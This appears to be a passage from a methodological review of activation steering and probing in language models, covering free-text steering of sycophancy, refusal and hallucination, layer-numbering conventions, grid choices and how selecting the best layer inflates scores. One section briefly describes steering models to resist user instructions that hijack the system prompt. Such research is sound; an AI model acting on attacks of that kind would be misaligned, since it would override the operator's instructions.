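| Shuffled labels | any vector from these examples has the effect | a letter or word that always goes with the behavior |
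| Opposite sign | disturbance always pushes the same way | a push toward a letter or answer word |
| New answer labels | the vector favors particular labels | no effect in free text |

### From multiple choice to free text

Raj also tested three behaviors in free text, using 24 prompts per behavior and the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior. The table gives the averages over the four models.

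| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, so the vector wasn't controlling it. Perhaps any disturbance makes a model's factual claims less reliable. If Raj had steered only toward hallucination, the result would have looked like a modest success.

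Gao and colleagues' free-text test of the published CAA vectors in Llama 2 agrees on two of the three behaviors. On a scale from 0 to 10, sycophancy rose by 1.11 and refusal didn't rise. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the same vectors strongly favored refusal and slightly reduced sycophancy. Hallucination rose by 1.60 in the free-text test, but almost all of this came from the 13B model, where it rose by 2.72. The rise of 0.29 in the 7B model could easily be due to chance.

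Some of the failures may come from the steering strength rather than the vector. Raj chose each strength on multiple-choice questions, where the model gives a single answer, and then applied it at every token of a long reply. A separate search on free text could find a better strength. The scores may also understate the damage, because Raj excluded 12 of the 288 comparisons, all in Llama 3.1, in which a reply never ended.

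Changing the subject of the questions was less of a problem than moving to free text. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and applied them to political questions, and vice versa, keeping the same layer and strength. The answers moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject typically had a little under half as much effect on the other.

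The limits on lost accuracy carried over less well. Under the 3-point limit, which applied to three other benchmarks, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10 points on average. With only 64 math problems per setting, the fall was clear in 14 of 56 cases, but it tended to be larger where the steering was stronger relative to the activations.

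## What papers disclose about tuning, and how selection inflates results

If researchers test many layers and report the best one, part of that layer's score is usually luck. With 32 equally useless layers and 100 test questions, the best layer can score about 10 percentage points above chance. Readers need to know which settings the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them, to judge whether a published result has this problem.

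The criticism that steering and probing papers leave out their layer, tokens, normalization, strength and tuning data is based on individual cases rather than a count of papers. The cases show which practices exist, but not how common they are.

### The settings behind one experiment

Deshpande and colleagues list 14 settings, from how they paired the training examples to how they added the vector, and give the value and the reason for each one they fixed. They write that they varied the steering strength, the model, the method of building the vector and the choice between one layer and all layers, and fixed the remaining twelve settings. Since that leaves only two varied settings on the list of 14, the model and the method are presumably not on it.

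A setting still affects the results when it is held fixed. Deshpande and colleagues compared methods using 128 training pairs and edits to the last token, and the ranking might change with 1,000 pairs or edits to every token. Nobody can check every combination, since even two values for each of the twelve fixed settings would give 4,096 versions of the experiment. But readers who know the fixed values can tell which other studies are comparable.

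They also report how often steering worked. They steered models to write examples of unwanted behavior, such as toxic text, and used the examples to train a classifier to detect it. Steering produced better training data than prompting for three of the four behaviors, but only 41 of 136 steering configurations (30%) beat prompting. Reporting only the first result would have wrongly suggested that a typical configuration beats prompting.

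### What "layer 20" means

A reader can know the layer number and still not know where the edit took place. Deshpande and colleagues count layers from 1, while Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) count from 0 in *AMBISTEER*. Researchers can also edit the input or the output of a layer. The table shows how many layers have processed the activation before an edit at "layer 20".

| | Edit to the input | Edit to the output |
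|---|---|---|
| Counting from 0 | 20 | 21 |
| Counting from 1 | 19 | 20 |

Deshpande and colleagues edit a layer's output and count layers from 1, so their edit at layer 20 comes after 20 layers. Turner and colleagues edit a layer's input but count from 0, so their edit at layer 20 comes at the same point.

A mistake of one layer can matter, as the sharp drop between layers 22 and 23 in Sinii and colleagues' math experiment shows.

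The layer number can also refer to different steps of the procedure, so the same number could describe an edit at one layer, at many or at all of them. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compare five steering methods in three open models and select a layer for each method. For contrastive activation addition, they both read and add the vector at the selected layer. For DIM, they read a difference of means at the selected layer but remove that direction from the activations at every layer. For LAT, they add a separate vector at each of a series of layers that ends at the selected one.

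### Choices at the edge of a grid

Researchers usually test a fixed set of steering strengths, called a grid. If the best strength is at either end of the grid, a value beyond that end might have worked better. If it is the smallest strength tested, steering also might not help at all. Researchers can fix this by extending the grid until the best value has worse values on both sides.

A choice at the edge of a very short grid is hard to interpret. For the methods that add a vector, Siu and colleagues try whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 and keep the combination of layer and strength that does best on validation data. Apart from zero, this gives only three magnitudes, and two of them (1 and 3) are at an edge, so a random choice among the three would be at an edge two thirds of the time.

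Siu and colleagues also discard any setting that changes the model's next-word predictions on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. The range of allowed strengths can therefore end partway through the grid. If a strength of 2 passes and 3 fails, 2 is the strongest setting available, and only a finer grid could show whether 2.5 would pass and work better.

Riedler and colleagues publish both their grids and the values they chose, so readers can check how often a chosen value lies at the edge of its grid. They steered three models that answer questions about images. When a question was ambiguous, such as one about "the man" in a picture of several men, they wanted the model to ask which man or to answer for each. They tested eight magnitudes for each type of vector and number of layers, and chose 72 magnitudes in all. Eight of these are the smallest in their grid and two are the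 largest. If every magnitude were equally likely to be chosen, about 18 would lie at an edge, so the grids seem to cover the right range in most cases.

However, eight of the ten edge choices are for one model, Qwen3-VL, and seven of those are at the smallest magnitude. This model probably needed weaker steering than the grid included. Riedler and colleagues set a limit of 5% on repetitive replies, and in one test every negative strength they tried on Qwen3-VL exceeded it. They used the weakest, −0.5, which made 6.3% of replies repetitive. A strength of −0.25 might have met the limit.

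The best score can also lie at an edge because of a flaw in the measure. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tried to make models follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicts it. By default, their method multiplies the contribution of the system's instruction by 3.5 and that of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25, in the attention heads that favor the user. They tested 24 combinations of these two strengths. At extreme strengths, the models seemed to resist hijacking better, partly because their text had broken down too far to carry out the attack. A search for the highest score could select one of these useless settings.

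### Tuning on separate data

Riedler and colleagues chose their layers and steering strengths on development sets separate from the test questions. They averaged the effect of each layer over three models and two datasets, and selected layer 21 for single-layer steering and layers 20 to 24 for five-layer steering. Choosing on either dataset alone gave the same layers, so the choice doesn't seem to depend on the particular sample. They then tuned the strength separately for each model, dataset and method.

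Tuning on separate data keeps luck from inflating the test score, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Riedler and colleagues chose layers using vectors built from multiple-choice questions, then reused those layers for vectors built from free-form answers. They found the multiple-choice vectors more consistently effective, but part of that advantage may come from using layers chosen for them.

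Results also depend on what the tuning optimizes for. Riedler and colleagues used development sets that contained only ambiguous questions, and chose the positive steering strengths that most often led the model to ask for clarification or list several answers. This encourages the model to respond that way even to clear questions. On test sets in which half the questions were clear, a written instruction alone produced an appropriate response an average of 61.6% of the time, and adding the tuned steering lowered this slightly to 59.0%.

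Riedler and colleagues' final method uses a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous, then steers toward or away from clarification accordingly, and it reached 77.0%. They present this as an 18-point gain over combining the instruction with steering, but the gain over the instruction alone is about 15 points. The 18-point gain would probably have been smaller if they had tuned the combination on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions.

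Zeng and colleagues use the same default strengths for all models and both benchmarks unless they state otherwise. They tested 24 combinations of strengths on part of IHEval, a benchmark on which they also report their main results. The average score was similar over a wide range of strengths, so the results don't depend on the exact values. The sweep can't replace tuning on separate data, because strengths that do well in it may suit those particular questions better than new ones. On the other benchmark, though, their method raised the share of replies that follow the system prompt from under 18% to between 70% and 92%, which is too large a gain to come from luck in choosing among 24 settings.

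Testing more than one strength also revealed a tradeoff between compliance and accuracy that neither setting would have shown alone. In a simpler version of the method, Zeng and colleagues scaled the entire system prompt and user message instead of just the conflicting instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the default strengths raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 82.9% but lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 8.5 points. Scaling the user message down by 25% instead of 75% raised compliance to 60.6% and lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

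### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* discloses that the researchers chose layers by their results. They steered five models toward subjects unrelated to the user's question and counted how often a model explicitly restarted its answer and did better on the second attempt while still being steered. This happened in 3.8% of replies from Llama 3.3 70B and in less than 1% from each of the four smaller models.

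For Gemma 2 27B, all the experiments were run at both layer 22 and layer 34, and layer 22 was kept because the model recovered more often there. The choice of layer 33 for Llama 3.3 70B was also based on results.

Because the researchers disclose these choices, readers can work out whether each one favors the main finding. Keeping the better layer for Gemma 2 27B works against the finding, since it raises the recovery rate of a smaller model. The choice for Llama 3.3 70B favors the finding, because the researchers steered that model at a depth of 0.41, compared with about 0.6 for three of the smaller models. If models recover more easily from earlier edits, as the researchers suggest, part of the difference in recovery rates may come from depth. Steering the smaller models at a depth of 0.41 would test this.

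The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on 20 new prompts about other subjects, and the model recovered in 5.0% of replies. So the original rate was not just luck with the first 38 prompts. But the new test doesn't show whether the models would still differ if they were all steered at the same depth.

How they set the strength also affected the result. In the main experiment, they adjusted it for each vector until the model's first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100. In a separate sweep that applied the same strength to all vectors, the recovery rate never rose above 1.0%. Anyone who tried to repeat the 3.8% result with a single strength would probably fail.

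### How choosing the best layer inflates its score

Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probes at all of them are useless, with a true accuracy of 50%. On 100 test questions, chance makes each layer's score vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. If the layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 2.07 standard deviations above the average. The best layer would therefore score about 60%. On new questions, the same layer would average 50%.

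Real layers are not independent. Each one adds to the same residual stream, so probes at neighboring layers tend to get the same questions right. If ρ is the correlation between any two layers' scores, the expected inflation is roughly

2.07 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test questions. The last factor appears because luck that all the layers share raises or lowers them together and has no effect on which one comes first. The table gives the inflation in percentage points for 32 layers with a true accuracy of 50%.

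| Test questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The number of questions affects inflation more than the number of settings does. With 100 questions, searching 1,024 pairs of layers instead of 32 single layers would raise inflation only from about 10 points to 16, even if all the pairs were independent. Searching the 32 single layers with 25 questions instead of 100 would double it to about 20 points. Inflation is also smaller when one layer is much better than the others, because that layer will score highest on almost any set of questions.

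Selection can also distort comparisons with control vectors. Suppose a researcher tests a steering vector at 32 layers, keeps the best layer, and tests a random vector only at that layer on the same questions. The steering vector then has 32 chances to score well by luck, compared with one for the random vector. Testing both on new questions removes this advantage.

### Measured cases

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of selection in models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They fitted probes at successive stages of six models, in trained and untrained versions, on three datasets, which gave 36 cases. In each case, they compared the test score of the stage that did best on the test data with that of the stage that did best on the validation data.

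Choosing the stage on the test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. It also changed the conclusion in nine cases, making an intermediate stage look better than the model's final stage even though the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the final one.

Results differ widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the results for each dataset, measured by AUROC for the first and last and by accuracy for the other.

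| Dataset | Test recordings | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (APAVA) | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| Imagined movement (BCI IV 2a) | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Imagined movement (Lee2019) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

As the formula predicts, the increase is largest for the smallest test set. The 159 Alzheimer's recordings also come from only four people. Recordings of the same person resemble each other, so they provide less information than 159 independent examples would.

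These figures include both luck and real differences between stages. They can't be negative, because no stage can beat the highest test score, and they grow when the stage selected on the validation data really is worse. This could easily happen with the Alzheimer's validation set, which has only 157 recordings. For one model, LuMamba, the stage selected on this set scored 0.139 below the final stage, so using the final stage without any search would have worked much better.

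Small differences in validation scores can also change a conclusion. For another model on the Alzheimer's data, Jeon and colleagues found that training improved the probe's score by 0.011 in one run and by 0.104 in another. Several stages had nearly equal validation scores, and the two runs selected different stages.

Selection seems to inflate results less for probes on language models. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, picking the layer with the best average on the test data would have raised the score by at most 0.004 over the layer they had fixed in advance.

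Riedler and colleagues chose a layer for their ambiguity classifiers by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on most of the training data and scores it on the rest. They then tested the selected probe on separate questions. The table shows both accuracies for the two datasets, as another check on whether selection inflated the results.

| Model | ClearVQA, cross-validation | ClearVQA, test | AQuA, cross-validation | AQuA, test |
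|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 77.2% | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Molmo2 | 79.1% | 78.3% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 77.2% | 78.0% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Accuracy fell by an average of one point. Selection may not explain the whole drop, since ClearVQA's training and test sets contain slightly different proportions of ambiguous questions. Riedler and colleagues also used cross-validation to choose which model's activations the classifier should read. Qwen3-VL scored highest on both datasets, so they chose it, but it came last on the ClearVQA test questions, though only by about a point.

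Several differences may explain why selection mattered more in the EEG study. Riedler and colleagues tested on 600 questions per dataset, nearly four times the number of Alzheimer's recordings. Their training and test questions also came from the same datasets, while the Alzheimer's probes were tested on new people. And in language models, probe accuracy often changes little between neighboring middle layers, so a poor choice among them lowers accuracy only slightly.

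Steering effects can also hold up well on new data, as the average effect did in Raj's study. But that average covers 109 settings, and results for individual settings can change more. Chance has a larger effect on sweeps that use open-ended text, because they may test each setting on only a few dozen prompts.

### What to report

Researchers already have most of the information a reader needs, so collecting it takes no extra work. Jeon and colleagues say the same of their own recommendations, which include choosing the layer on validation data and publishing the full curve over layers.

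| What to report | Finding that shows why | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Layers read and edited, where counting starts, and whether the edit is to the input or output | The math score fell from 35.5% to 20.9% between neighboring layers (Sinii and colleagues) | None |
| Tokens read and edited, including template markers | Llama 2 7B Chat broke down at a strength of 5 with edits to every prompt token, and at 80 with edits to the last one (Gao, Zhang and colleagues) | None |
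| Length of the added vector relative to the activations | Raw vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across models (Wu and colleagues) | One pass over a few prompts |
| All strengths tried, and the one chosen | The weakest negative strength tried was still too strong for Qwen3-VL in one test (Riedler and colleagues) | None, or a few runs to extend the grid |
| Scores on the tuning data and on separate test data | Choosing on test data added up to 0.191 (Jeon and colleagues) | One run at the chosen setting |
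| Scores at every layer tested | Near-ties changed the benefit of training from 0.011 to 0.104 (Jeon and colleagues) | None |
| How the researchers tuned competing methods | A tuned baseline did worse than a written instruction alone (Riedler and colleagues) | Up to one full search per method |
| Share of inputs that move the wrong way | About a third did so on multiple-choice tests (Braun and colleagues) | None |

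A final run on separate data takes little compute compared with the search before it. Hundia and colleagues' full sweep took 110 runs per behavior, so one more run of the same size would add less than 1%, and a test set ten times as large would add about 9%.

Tuning competing methods is the only item that takes much compute, since each method may need its own layer and strength. With a sweep of that size, comparing four methods fairly would take 440 runs per behavior. A researcher without enough compute for this can give every method the same smaller number of runs and report that number.
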